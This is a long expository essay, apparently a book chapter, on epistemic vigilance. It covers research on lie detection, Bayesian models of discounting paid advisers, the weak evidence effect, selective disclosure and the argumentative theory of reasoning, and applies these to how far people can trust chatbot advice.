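Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, argues more broadly in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than is commonly supposed. To decide whether to trust a speaker, he says, we should ask whether she has reason to make the effort to give us good information, not look for signs that she is lying. Her reasons depend on how closely her interests match ours and what she stands to lose if she is wrong. Listeners also keep track of what speakers have committed themselves to, so a speaker who turns out to be wrong loses more trust if she was confident than if she was hesitant. Propaganda and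 advertising, Mercier adds, mostly fail to persuade people who were not already inclined to agree. In his view, people go wrong more often by rejecting good information than by accepting bad information.

Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013), in *Overlooking the Obvious*, tested how much knowing a speaker's motive helps people detect lies. They asked 32 students to describe a high school course that they had especially liked or disliked. Beforehand, each student learned that one answer, such as saying she had liked the course, would let her leave at once, while the other would mean watching a clock for another fifteen minutes. All 32 gave the convenient answer, which for half of them was a lie.

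Other students then judged who had lied. They were right 58% of the time when they watched and listened to the descriptions, and 97% of the time when they saw only a video of someone giving the instructions and so knew which answer would be convenient. Knowing the motive helped far more than watching the speaker, as one would expect from Mercier's argument.

In the last experiment, judges saw the instructions and then a silent video of the student describing the course. The silent videos were useless on their own, since people who saw nothing else scored 51%. Judges who saw both scored 76%, about twenty points lower than people who saw only the instructions. The instructions gave them almost all the information they needed, but they let the student's gestures change their minds. In an earlier experiment, judges who could also hear the speaker scored 99%.

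Bond and colleagues acknowledge that they had created an unusually decisive motive. In ordinary life, some people resist temptation, and listeners may not know what a speaker stands to gain. Even a known motive may not help. A man on trial for murder wants the jury to think him innocent whether or not he did it, so jurors can't infer his guilt or innocence from that motive. It is easier to see what a salesman gains, but knowing about his commission isn't enough to work out how far to discount his advice.

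People also neglect other useful facts, such as how common deception is. Schul and colleagues told participants in advance that no more than a third of the events they would judge were deceptive. Participants could have scored at least 67% by calling every event truthful. Instead they tried to pick out the deceptive ones and scored less than 60%.

A listener can build up a speaker's track record only if he eventually learns whether the speaker was right, and even then he may have forgotten who told him. Reputation lets him draw on other people's experience. In a small group, where many people have dealt with a speaker and can gossip about her, her reputation will stay fairly close to how she behaves. In a large society, people often pass on opinions of someone they have never met because everyone else seems to hold them. Sperber and colleagues call vigilance "short-sighted" at this scale.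 A listener who relies on hearsay also needs to know how careful his informants were. Thomas Castelain and colleagues call this "second-order vigilance" and have begun to study it in children, in work described in the Comparative Minds Research Group's *Trusting the vigilant*.

The reply to Michaelian therefore succeeds in part. A score of 54% with strangers on video does not show that people are easy to deceive, because the viewers lacked most of what they would normally know about a speaker. But according to the reply, vigilance depends on listeners having and using such knowledge, and the experiments on motives and on the frequency of lies show that they sometimes ignore it. The reply does not show that vigilance is strongly effective in Michaelian's sense. A listener who knows nothing about a speaker's motives or past depends mostly on the speaker being honest.

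### When lying costs the speaker nothing

Both explanations of why speakers are honest depend on conditions that can fail. Michaelian himself suggests that a strong tendency to believe people may have suited small groups, where lies were soon discovered, better than it suits societies where people deal with many strangers only once. For example, a swindler who sells fake concert tickets outside a station will never see his customers again, feels no guilt, and has told his story so often that it takes no effort, so none of the deterrents to lying on Michaelian's list restrains him. His customers have no record to consult and will learn little from his face. They can notice that he wants their money, but that doesn't distinguish him from an honest person selling a spare ticket.

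The things that discourage people from lying are missing or uncertain in a chatbot. There is no good reason to assume that guilt restrains it, or that a false paragraph is harder for it to produce than a true one. Its lack of a face probably matters little, because faces reveal little about whether a speaker is lying. The company behind it does have a reputation to protect, which gives it a reason to make the answers accurate, especially where customers are likely to discover errors. If the chatbot is wrong about the kitchen wall, the man will find out soon after he removes it. If he asks whether a proposed tax would lower wages, he will probably never learn whether the answer was right, and a misleading answer might do the company no harm.

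On such questions, a good reputation earned elsewhere is weak evidence, since the chatbot may answer checkable questions well because people check them. The most helpful evidence for the man would be a record of how the chatbot has done on questions like his, compiled by people who could find out the truth and did not depend on the company for information.

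## The adviser paid to recommend: how far to discount a motivated speaker

A listener who cannot tell from a speaker's manner whether she is honest may still know what she gains if he believes her. In the experiment by Bond and colleagues, listeners needed to know little else, because every student gave the convenient answer. Most motivated speakers, those who gain if the listener believes or acts in a certain way, are harder to judge. A friend who earns $100 when you sign up for a credit card may recommend it for the money, because it is a good card, or both. You should presumably trust her advice less than if she earned nothing, but it is not obvious how much less.

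Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, worked out how far an ideal reasoner would discount a motivated speaker's advice. They started from the Rational Speech Acts framework, a mathematical theory of how people understand one another. In this theory, a listener imagines how a speaker chooses her words, then reasons backwards from the words to what led her to choose them. Earlier versions assumed that the speaker wanted either only to help the listener or only to deceive him. Oktar and colleagues allowed for speakers in between.

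### Reasoning backwards from a recommendation

Suppose a speaker recommends a credit card. Let L be the listener's reward, which is what he gains if he takes the card, and let S be the speaker's reward, which is what she gains if he takes it. Her benevolence is λ (the Greek letter lambda), a number from 0 to 1. The value she places on his taking the card is then

λL + (1 − λ)S

A speaker with a λ of 1 is purely altruistic and considers only what the listener gains, while one with a λ of 0 is purely selfish and considers only what she gains herself. In either case, she tends to say whatever is most likely to make the listener do what she values most, though the model allows for some randomness in what people say.

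Suppose taking the card would leave the listener $50 worse off than keeping the one he has, and would earn the speaker a $200 bonus. If she cares about the two of them equally, λ is 0.5 and his taking the card is worth 75 to her (0.5 × −50 + 0.5 × 200), so she recommends it. If λ were 0.9, it would be worth −25 and she would keep quiet. She would also keep quiet with a λ of 0.5 if the bonus were only $10, since it would then be worth −20. How much doubt a bonus should raise therefore depends on how much she cares about him.

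The listener is trying to find out L. For each possible value of L, he estimates how likely the speaker would be to recommend the card if that value were the true one, given S and λ. He multiplies this by how likely he thought that value was before she spoke. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence. If he is unsure what she earns or how much she cares about him, he does the calculation for each possibility and gives more weight to the more likely ones.

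A large bonus makes a recommendation less informative by "explaining it away". A wet lawn is evidence that it rained overnight, but much weaker evidence once you learn somebody left the sprinkler on. Similarly, the speaker may have recommended the card because it is good or because she will earn $1,000. Once the listener knows about the $1,000, he no longer needs the card's quality to explain her recommendation. The bonus weakens his evidence that the card is good without giving him evidence that it is bad.

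This example is much simpler than the model, and its numbers are invented. Half of all cards are good, so the listener starts with a probability of 0.50 that a given card is good. A disinterested adviser usually recommends good cards and rarely bad ones. A purely selfish adviser, paid by the card companies, recommends nearly everything.

| Adviser | Good cards recommended | Bad cards recommended | Belief after a recommendation |
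|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | 80% | 20% | 0.80 |
| Selfish and paid | 90% | 90% | 0.50 |
| Equally likely to be either | 85% | 55% | 0.61 |

The last row averages the two above it. A listener who has no idea which adviser he is facing should expect her to recommend a good card 85% of the time and a bad one 55% of the time. If she recommends a card, his belief that it is good should therefore be 0.85/(0.85 + 0.55), or about 0.61.

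The answer is lower than 0.65, the midpoint between 0.80 and 0.50, because the recommendation is also evidence about the adviser. The selfish adviser recommends 90% of all cards and the disinterested one only 50%, so a recommendation raises the probability that the adviser is selfish from 50% to 64%. If the adviser instead declines to recommend the card, she is probably disinterested (83%), and the listener's belief that the card is good should fall to 0.25. This is a larger change than a recommendation should produce, because a paid adviser has little reason to stay silent.

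In simulations by Oktar and colleagues, a listener who was certain that the speaker was purely self-interested completely ignored what she said. That would be reasonable if he had judged her correctly, but if he hadn't, nothing she said could correct his mistake.

### Bonuses from nothing to $1,000

The same researchers tested the model in two experiments, reported in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025). In one, 626 American adults each read about choosing a credit card, buying a house or taking a prescribed medicine. In the credit-card version, a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner claimed to have done a lot of research and recommended a card called DoubleCash. The adviser stood to earn nothing, $10, $100 or $1,000. Participants considered all 16 combinations of adviser and payment, and rated how far they agreed that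 the card was a much better choice for them than other cards. The house and medicine versions worked the same way, with commissions for estate agents and drug-company payments to doctors.

Participants trusted the advice less as the payment grew, but the payment mattered less when the adviser cared about them. They also rated how much each adviser cared and how good it would be to get each payment, and the researchers put these ratings into the model. Its predictions for the 16 combinations closely followed participants' average ratings, with correlations of .96 for credit cards, .94 for houses and .99 for medicines. It predicted individual participants less well, with an average correlation of .60, partly because one person's answers are noisier than an average of many.

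A simpler rule, which subtracts how much the adviser gains from how much she cares, explained 31.9% of the variation in people's ratings, against 31.7% for the model. The rule also scored better on a measure that penalises complexity. The model was better at predicting how much difference a payment made with each adviser. You might expect a stranger to mislead you for $10 but not a friend, whereas the rule subtracts the same amount for both. But the two made such similar predictions overall that this experiment could not show which was closer to how people think.

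### When the listener shares the bonus

The crude rule and the model give different results when a payment to the adviser is also good for the listener. The crude rule still subtracts the payment, but an ideal reasoner would trust the advice more. In the other experiment, 555 adults read versions of the same stories in which the listener also stood to gain. The card company split the bonus equally between the adviser and the new customer. Houses that had to sell quickly carried both a high commission and a steep discount, and drug companies paid doctors according to how successfully they had treated patients.

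Here, larger payments raised people's trust. The model's predictions correlated with average ratings at .96 in all three stories, while the crude rule's predictions correlated negatively, at −.59 for cards, −.21 for houses and −.49 for medicines. A rule that added the payment instead of subtracting it would have done well here but failed in the earlier experiment. People may switch between simple rules, as the researchers acknowledge, but they would then need a way to tell which rule suits the situation.

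The stories made that unusually easy. Participants read an explanation of how the adviser's gain was tied to their own, answered a question about it and were told whether they were right. The researchers excluded another 83 people who still did not understand the arrangement. Outside an experiment, people seldom explain to a customer how an agent's commission relates to the price of the house, and chatbot users rarely know what the chatbot is meant to get them to do unless someone tells them.

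The high correlations show that ratings rose and fell in the right places, but not that people discounted advice by the right amount, since they could have been too trusting or too suspicious throughout. The participants themselves also judged how much each adviser cared, so a man who wrongly believes that his doctor cares only about money would fit the model well if he ignored her advice. For this reason, the researchers suggest that the model could help explain political polarisation. If the supporters of two parties each assume that the other side's speakers are selfish, they can hear the same testimony and end up further apart, though each is reasoning correctly from that assumption. Wu, Liu, Oktar and their co-authors (2025) have since used the model as a benchmark to test whether language models allow for a speaker's motives.

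In an earlier pilot study with 77 participants, some people counted a recommendation against the card. When a stranger stood to gain from recommending it, its average rating fell below neutral, meaning worse than other cards. A recommendation can't lower belief this far in the simplified example, where even the most selfish adviser leaves it at 0.50. To go lower, the listener must think that bonuses tend to come with bad cards, perhaps because a company has to pay people to push a card that nobody would otherwise choose.

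The model used in the later experiments can represent this with a number, ρ (rho), for how closely the two rewards are linked. If ρ is 0, the rewards are unrelated and a large bonus is no evidence about the card. If ρ is 0.6, a large bonus raises the chance that the card is good from 0.5 to 0.8, before the listener considers the adviser's opinion. If ρ is −0.6, a large bonus lowers that chance to 0.2. A listener who takes a paid recommendation as a reason to avoid the product is therefore relying on a belief about how companies set bonuses, which may be true for credit cards but not for houses.

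### A feeble argument from a keen advocate

A listener can also learn from the quality of the reasons a speaker gives for a recommendation. Suppose a prosecutor calls a single witness, whose circumstantial evidence points slightly towards guilt. Jurors may then think the defendant more likely to be innocent than before, which psychologists call the weak evidence effect. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, argue that this seemingly irrational response makes sense if the jurors expect a prosecutor to present her best evidence. Weak evidence then suggests that she has nothing better.

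They tested this with a game called the Stick Contest, in which two contestants can see five sticks, each between one and nine inches long. A judge cannot see the sticks and has to say whether their average length is more or less than five inches. One contestant wins if the judge says "longer" and the other if the judge says "shorter". Each may show the judge one stick, and the judge knows which answer each contestant wants.

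Imagine that the "longer" contestant shows a six-inch stick. If she picked it at random, it is slight evidence for her side, because six is above five. But if it is her longest stick, the other four are six inches or shorter, and the average is almost certainly below five. Assume that each stick is equally likely to be any whole number of inches from one to nine. The probability that the average is above five starts at 47%. A six-inch stick raises it to 54% if she chose at random and lowers it to 3% if she chose her longest. An eight-inch stick raises it to 68% if she chose at random, but lowers it slightly, to 46%, if she chose her longest.

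Barnett and colleagues had 723 people play the game. They first asked the players which of five example sticks each contestant would show, and 67% expected the contestant to pick the one that most helped her case. Everyone then acted as judge, saw a single stick, and marked their view on a slider where 50 was neutral. When the stick was only an inch on the contestant's side of the midpoint, her evidence counted against her among those who expected her to show her best, who averaged 34.7, while the others averaged 50.1.

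This pattern is hard to explain without supposing that people thought about how the contestant had chosen her stick. But it is not decisive, because Barnett and colleagues did not assign people to expect one thing or the other. The 33% who didn't expect the strongest stick may have differed in other ways, such as by paying less attention, although they had passed attention checks and many gave sensible reasons for their choice. Everyone also had to think about the contestants' tactics before judging, which may have prompted reasoning they would not otherwise have done. A rival theory, in which people count any evidence below some minimum strength as negative, fitted the judgments almost as well, but it does not explain why the effect depended on what people expected of the speaker.

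The effect also depends on what the speaker could have shown. If a professor's reference letter says only that James has very good handwriting, it suggests that he has few other merits, because she would know of them. A neighbour who knows his handwriting only from a birthday card could write the same sentence and imply nothing about his other merits. A clever advocate may also hold back her strongest evidence to seem fair, so a moderate argument from her is weaker evidence that she has nothing better. Perfors, Navarro and Shafto, in *Stronger evidence isn't always better*, point out that what a speaker reveals depends partly on what her listeners will conclude about her, and that listeners judge her bias as well as the facts.

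Too many reasons can also arouse suspicion. In *The lady doth protest too much!*, Pulapura, Rohde and colleagues argue that people do not usually justify something they expect others to accept anyway. They found that when a speaker gave seemingly unnecessary reasons for what she had done, listeners inferred that she had expected them to disagree. This also seemed to make the reasons less effective, but the researchers say they need further experiments to be sure.

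### Choosing among true facts

Every stick in the Stick Contest was real, so a contestant could mislead the judge only by choosing which one to show. People with something to sell often mislead in the same way. *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an investigator funded by a drug company who truthfully reports that some patients improved but leaves out that most did not. A listener who checked her statement would find it correct.

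In *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*, Allen, Tohidi and colleagues (2025) report a randomised experiment in which false information changed people's opinions no more than true information selected to favour one side. Removing every falsehood from an argument would therefore do little to protect people from a speaker who can choose which true facts to present.

Fang and colleagues simulated two kinds of listener to see how a listener might protect himself from being misled. The credulous listener assumed that speakers were trying to inform him. He learned quickly from those who were, but others easily misled him. The vigilant listener considered what else the speaker could have said. When a speaker for the company says that some patients improved, he notices that "most patients improved" would have served the company better, and infers that it was probably false.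 He worked out the truth even when the speaker cared only about persuading him, but he needed more statements to do it, and he also learned more slowly from honest speakers.

These simulations show what vigilance could achieve but not what people do. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) studied 414 students who played a game for money. Each game began with an urn that was equally likely to be red or yellow. In the red urn, 45% of the balls were marked A and 25% were marked B, while in the yellow urn 10% were marked A and 20% were marked B. The rest were marked C or D, letters that were more common in the yellow urn. One student, the sender, knew the urn's colour and saw some balls drawn from it. She could show another student, the receiver, only one of these balls in some sessions and up to three in others. The receiver then stated how likely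 it was that the urn was red. The sender earned more the higher the receiver's answer was, and the receiver earned more on average for being accurate.

Both students knew how many balls the sender had to choose from, and that number greatly affects what the ball she shows implies about the urn. In the sessions where she could show one ball, if she always showed her best, an A makes the probability of a red urn 82% when it was her only ball and 60% when it was the best of ten. When it was the best of fifty, the probability is 50%, because almost anyone with fifty balls has an A to show. A B suggests a red urn if it was her only ball (56%), but if it was the best of ten, she had no As and the probability is below 1%, which is another example of the weak evidence effect.

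Receivers became more sceptical as the sender had more balls to choose from, but they still overestimated the chance of a red urn in every version of the game. They made similar mistakes about balls that senders withheld and balls that senders selected, but selection distorted their judgments more overall because it happened much more often. Requiring senders to disclose a certain amount of evidence would not have helped much, since those with many balls already showed nearly as many as they could. When the urn was yellow, some senders did not show the balls that would have made it look red, even though their pay encouraged them to.

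Other research suggests that people don't allow enough for selection. Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2026), in *When a helpful bias is unhelpful*, had people guess the size and position of a rectangle from clues, and report limitations in how people reasoned about clues that were random or deliberately misleading. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites a study by Fang and others, which found that listeners were not vigilant about inferences that a speaker could exploit. The students in the urn game had the advantage of knowing how many balls the sender had seen and of learning the truth after each of 30 rounds, whereas someone who reads one argument from a drug company doesn't know how many trials it ran.

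### When a good argument deserves a discount

A listener can thus be right to doubt a conclusion even if he finds nothing wrong with the argument for it. He has a higher-order reason for doubt, which is that the speaker would probably have argued for the conclusion whether or not it was true. But he discounts the argument correctly only if he is right about several other things.

One of these is how easily the speaker could have made an equally good case for something false. In the simplified example, the selfish adviser's recommendation was worthless because she recommended 90% of bad cards and 90% of good ones. Suppose the listener ignores bare recommendations and asks her for an argument in which he can find no fault. If she can produce one for 90% of good cards but only 30% of bad ones, her argument should raise his belief that a card is good from 0.50 to 0.75 (0.9/1.2), however selfish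 she is. If she is skilful enough to produce one for 90% of bad cards too, it should not raise his belief at all.

The other extreme is an argument that nobody could make for a false conclusion. Someone who says that 91 is not a prime number because 7 × 13 = 91 has given a complete proof, and it doesn't matter who is paying her. Most arguments fall between this and a bare recommendation. The listener can check some of the premises, has to take others on trust, and cannot know what the speaker left out. Her motives should affect how much he trusts the parts he cannot check.

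The listener also needs to know roughly what the speaker gains, how much she cares about him, and whether she gains at his expense or along with him. If he treats a weak argument as evidence against her case, he assumes that she had other evidence to choose from, would have known of anything stronger, and would have wanted to use it. If she had only a minute to speak, or did not know the subject well, the weakness of her argument is not evidence against her case.

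Suppose the chatbot that told the man about his kitchen wall belongs to a firm that knocks down walls. He now has a new reason to discount its answer. He can still see for himself that the joists run parallel to the wall and that no upstairs wall stands on it, and the firm's interest in the job does not change either fact. But that interest does give him a reason to wonder what the chatbot left out. Before he trusts the answer, he could ask whether anything else, such as a steel beam, rests on the wall, and have someone who will not be paid for the demolition inspect it.

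## Logic problems solved in discussion: reasoning as a check on arguments

Paul Grice's definition of what it is for a speaker to mean something requires that she intend her listener to believe her partly because he recognises that she wants him to. Someone who gives an argument has no such intention, because she is not asking to be trusted. Grice wrote that "the premises, not trust in U, are supposed to do the work," where U is the speaker. He left this difficulty unsolved and kept his definition. Sperber and colleagues think that someone who gives an argument both tells her listener that the conclusion follows and shows him that it does, much as a woman who says she has a seashell in her pocket could also take it out.

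In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Mercier and Sperber argue that reasoning is mainly for exchanging arguments. From this view they derive the testable prediction that people will be biased when they produce arguments and more demanding when they judge other people's.

### What reasoning would be like if it were for arguing

Mercier and Sperber use "reasoning" narrowly, to mean thinking about a conclusion together with the grounds for it. A man who believes that Joan is in the garden and then hears her voice in the living room changes his mind without considering any reasons, so he isn't reasoning in this sense. Even when people do reason, they rely on intuition to judge whether the grounds support the conclusion. Most people, for example, find "I think, therefore I am" convincing at once, although philosophers still disagree about what makes it a good argument.

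Barbara answered Andy's doubts about Steve's girlfriend with an argument instead of asking him to take her word for it. A listener like Andy benefits if he can tell good arguments from bad ones, because he can then accept true claims he would otherwise have dismissed. As listeners become better judges, speakers need better arguments, and Mercier and Sperber describe the result as a kind of arms race.

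The theory predicts that people will look mostly for arguments on their own side, since a speaker gains little by making her opponent's case. It also predicts that they will reason best when talking with people who disagree with them. The more traditional view, that reasoning helps individuals correct their own intuitions, has trouble explaining why people who think alone so rarely look for evidence that they are wrong.

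### Four cards

Much of the evidence comes from the selection task, a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1966. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. You can see an E, a K, a 4 and a 7. The rule is that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether the rule is true?

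People tend to choose the E and the 4, but the correct answer is the E and the 7. An odd number on the back of the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel on the back of the 7. Nothing on the back of the 4 could break the rule, because it allows both vowels and consonants to go with even numbers. The K doesn't matter either, because the rule doesn't restrict which numbers go with consonants.

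Only about 10% of people get this right on their own. According to Mercier and Sperber, the E and the 4 catch people's attention because the rule mentions vowels and even numbers, and people then use reasoning to justify choosing those cards instead of checking the choice. When experimenters change the rule to say that a card with a vowel does *not* have an even number on the other side, people still choose the E and the 4, which is now correct.

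People do much better if they want the rule to be false. Dawson and colleagues (2002) used rules that applied a stereotype to every member of a group. Over half of the people tested on a negative stereotype of their own group chose the right cards, compared with under 20% of everyone else.

Discussion helps even more. Moshman and Geil (1998) found that 70% to 80% of people solved the original puzzle when they discussed it in small groups, compared with 10% to 20% of people working alone. Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) found a smaller improvement, from 9% to 50%. On problems like this, a group member who understands the answer usually convinces the others, a pattern that psychologists call "truth wins".

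Mercier and Sperber argue that group members don't just defer to whoever seems cleverest, because in transcripts of the discussions most people give up their first answer only after someone has thoroughly convinced them that it is wrong. Intelligence also correlates only modestly (.33) with success on the puzzle, so deferring to the cleverest person would often fail. And some groups find an answer that none of their members had at the start. Greater effort alone doesn't seem to explain the groups' success either, since paying individuals for correct answers makes little difference.

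### Good arguments against confident people

The person with the right answer may also be the most confident, and the others may be responding to her confidence rather than her arguments. Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997) gave pairs of people easy mathematical problems. In 12 pairs the more confident member was wrong, and seven of these pairs adopted her answer. Trouche, Sander and Mercier tried to separate the influence of arguments from that of confidence in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014).

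In the first experiment, 42 students in Paris solved three short problems. In one of them, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. After each problem, the students read someone else's printed argument, with no sign of how confident or knowledgeable that person was. Students who had the wrong answer and read an argument for the right one changed their minds in 18 of 40 cases (45%). Students who had the right answer and read an argument for the wrong one changed their minds in none of 35 cases.

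Another experiment used a puzzle about three people. Paul is looking at Linda, and she is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, whatever Linda's own status. A married Linda would be looking at an unmarried man, Patrick, and an unmarried Linda would have a married man, Paul, looking at her. Most people say there is no way to tell, because they do not know whether Linda is married.

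Of 166 people who gave the usual wrong answer, 65 (39%) changed their minds after reading one argument for the right answer, and 62 of them could then explain it. The more confident half changed their minds about as often as the less confident half (42% compared with 36%, a difference small enough to be due to chance).

Trouche and colleagues also checked that the wording of the argument wasn't what persuaded people. They asked a new group whether a married person was looking at another *married* person. The correct answer is that there is no way to tell. They then showed the group the same argument for "yes", which was no longer valid, and only one of 26 people accepted it.

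But everyone who resisted a bad argument in these experiments had already chosen the right answer. The results show that a good argument can persuade people who are confident in a wrong answer. They are much weaker evidence that someone with no idea of the answer would recognize a bad argument.

When 87 Swiss students tried the puzzle about Linda, 22% solved it alone and 63% after discussing it in groups. All 11 groups in which somebody had started with the right answer adopted it, although in four of them another member was more confident. The researchers had excluded one other group, which rejected a member's right answer on the reasonable ground that some people, such as widowers, are not clearly either married or unmarried. Of the 55 students whose groups found the right answer, 31 then solved two new versions alone, which means that many of them had understood the argument rather than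 just gone along with it.

French ten-year-olds behaved in much the same way on two arithmetic problems, where 14 of the 15 groups with a member who knew the right answer adopted it. On a problem about a stamp collector who buys and sells, only eight of 13 such groups did, and the most confident child often prevailed even when wrong. The children who had solved this problem could explain their answers, so groups sometimes follow a confident member over one with a sound argument, even when the answer is provable.

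A listener's opinion of the speaker might also affect how good her argument seems to him. Mercier and Sperber (2019) predict that it affects how much effort he puts into understanding her reasons, but not what he concludes from a given amount of effort. They report an experiment in which people read equally strong arguments from sources they either highly trusted or highly distrusted. Trust did not seem to change how people evaluated the arguments, as one would expect if people judge arguments by their premises, though the experiment may have missed a small effect.

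### Rejecting one's own argument

To compare how people treat their own arguments and other people's, researchers need to keep the arguments the same. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, did this by presenting participants' own arguments as someone else's. They asked 237 Americans to solve five logic problems online and explain their answers. The participants then saw each problem again with a reminder of their own answer, read someone else's answer and argument, and could change their minds. On one problem, the reminder showed an answer they had not given, and the "other person's" answer and argument were the ones they had given a few minutes earlier.

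Later, 53% of the participants said they had noticed, and the researchers excluded them. Of the remaining participants, 56% rejected their own argument. The rejection rate was 66% for arguments supporting wrong answers, but only 41% for those supporting right answers.

In a second experiment, 174 people first gave a quick answer to each problem and then wrote an argument for it. Writing an argument did little to help them find mistakes. On the problem the researchers later used for the trick, 17% of those with a wrong quick answer changed it, and so did 13% of those with a right one. When the researchers presented participants' own arguments as someone else's, participants who missed the trick rejected 69% of the arguments for wrong answers and 43% of the arguments for right ones.

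Trouche and colleagues call this "selective laziness". According to the argumentative theory, a speaker saves effort by starting with any passable argument, because her listener will tell her what is wrong with it and she can then improve it. A listener who was equally lazy would risk being misled.

Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* offers the sceptical interpretation that the people who missed the trick may not have been paying much attention. Participants who had answered correctly were indeed more likely to notice it (64% against 41% in the first experiment). But inattention does not easily explain why those who missed it rejected more bad arguments than good ones. A more serious difficulty is that the false reminder gave everyone who had been wrong the right answer, labelled as their own. Some of them may have recognised that it was right without thinking much about the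 argument.

The participants also often misjudged arguments. In the two experiments combined, those who missed the trick accepted 58% of their arguments for right answers and 33% of those for wrong ones. If half of the arguments they met were for right answers, 64% of the arguments they accepted would be for right answers (0.58 / (0.58 + 0.33)).

### When listeners already have an opinion

Unlike these problems, most disagreements don't have answers that one person can prove to another. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) asked supporters and opponents of the death penalty to evaluate two studies of whether it deters crime. One study seemed to show that it does and the other that it does not, though their methods were almost identical. Mercier and Sperber report that participants judged the study that contradicted their opinion to be much more poorly conducted. Such evidence can even strengthen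 people's original opinions, which psychologists call attitude polarisation.

This seems to contradict the claim that people judge arguments more fairly than they produce them. Mercier and Sperber reply that the participants were asked to evaluate the studies but mostly produced arguments for or against them. The participants already had an opinion, so they treated an unwelcome study as an opponent's argument. In other experiments, people often spent longer on arguments whose conclusions they disagreed with, and spent most of that time looking for counterarguments. Taber and Lodge (2006) found that polarisation on political questions was easiest to observe among the best-informed people, who can think of more objections. Two attempts to replicate polarisation failed, which Mercier and Sperber attribute partly to participants whose opinions were already so extreme that the scale could not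 record a further shift.

Mercier and Sperber's reply makes the theory harder to test. If every biased evaluation counts as producing arguments, no evaluation could show that the theory is wrong, though the time people spend on counterarguments provides some independent evidence. The reply also concedes a good deal. They say that people can judge arguments without bias when they have "no particular axe to grind", but a vigilant listener often has to judge an argument against something he already believes and cares about.

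Treating unwelcome evidence more strictly is not always a bias. Someone with good grounds for a belief has some reason to doubt a study that contradicts it, just as he has reason to doubt a speaker who contradicts it. It is harder to justify his becoming more confident in the belief after reading two similar studies with opposite results.

People can judge arguments well on some questions that have no provable answer. Petty and Cacioppo (1979) gave students arguments for introducing a comprehensive final examination. One strong argument cited data showing that graduate schools prefer applicants who have passed such an exam, while a weak one quoted a graduate student who thought undergraduates should take the exam because graduate students had to. The strong arguments had much more influence than the weak ones on students whom the change would affect. Some commentators objected that the researchers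 had chosen the arguments by testing beforehand which ones people found strong. Mercier and Sperber answer that the strong arguments do support their conclusion better, which seems right in this example.

Trouche and colleagues suggest that the puzzle about Linda produced so little of the bias found with the death penalty because the argument was short enough for some people to see the point immediately, before they began looking for objections. If so, people may be less open to longer arguments about subjects on which they have strong views. The researchers say they would need to test this with other arguments and beliefs.

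Mercier and Sperber expect that when nobody can prove the answer, good arguments will persuade a group but won't necessarily lead it to the truth. Levin and Druyan (1993) gave 13-year-olds a physics problem that required them to distinguish ordinary speed from angular speed, and discussion led to more wrong answers. Trouche and colleagues think the children who were wrong may have had sensible arguments, given what the group understood. If everyone starts with the same mistaken view, discussion can also strengthen it, because people add reasons for it that nobody challenges.

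### The dispute about evolution

Several commentators on the 2011 article agreed that argument may be an important function of reasoning but proposed other functions. The psychologist Jonathan Evans suggested that reasoning might have evolved for argument and later come to help individuals think ahead. The philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Kritika Yegnashankaran proposed that its function is private deliberation, even though it takes the form of a dialogue. Other commentators thought that people might argue to display their intelligence.

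Mercier and Sperber answer that argument is the main function of reasoning but not necessarily the only one. They ask why reasoning would take the form of a dialogue if it were mainly for private thought, since programmers do not usually design reasoning software as two sides arguing with each other. They also argue that people who wanted to show off would look for the best possible argument, whereas most people offer the first one that seems good enough.

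They also admit that other theories make most of the same predictions, so the experiments are better evidence of how people reason than of why they came to reason that way. Listeners can use the findings without settling the evolutionary question, but the proposed history is relevant to how well they will cope with an unfamiliar kind of speaker.

### A listener facing a far more fluent arguer

Mercier and Sperber describe an arms race among people who sometimes spoke and sometimes listened, so their skill in judging arguments could keep pace with their skill in making them. They note that a speaker can still abuse argument by making arguments her listeners can't follow. A chatbot can write fluent arguments on far more subjects than any one person knows, and people's ability to judge arguments has had no comparable chance to adapt to it.

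The theory predicts that this fluency will make little difference when the listener can check every step. A chatbot's explanation of the puzzle about Linda should persuade people about as well as a stranger's did, and a polished argument for the wrong answer should not persuade anyone who understands the puzzle. Someone who thinks little of chatbots might not bother to follow the explanation, but if he does, he should judge it much as he would judge the same explanation from a person.

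A person who lacks the concepts needed to judge an argument is in the position of the 13-year-olds with the physics problem. He will tend to favour the best argument he can understand, and a skilled enough arguer may be able to give him a good one for either side. Outside logic puzzles, many arguments also depend on factual premises that he cannot check.

A person discussing a question alone with a chatbot lacks the help of a group, whose members look for flaws in one another's arguments. He has to think of every objection himself, and the chatbot may answer each one immediately. If he gives in when he runs out of objections, he may accept a false conclusion because he did not know enough to challenge it. But if he cares a great deal about the question, he may keep searching until he finds an objection that satisfies him, however sound the argument is.

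If the man with the kitchen wall listened to a builder argue with the chatbot, he would hear objections he could not have thought of himself and could judge how well the chatbot answered them.

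## Chatbots arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) considers whether believers in conspiracy theories seem to ignore evidence because nobody has shown them good enough evidence that answers their own reasons for believing. In the experiments, believers told a chatbot which theory they believed and why, and it replied with counterevidence on those points. These conversations lowered belief in the theory by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A control group talked to the chatbot about something unrelated. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the chatbot's claims true, the rest misleading and none false.

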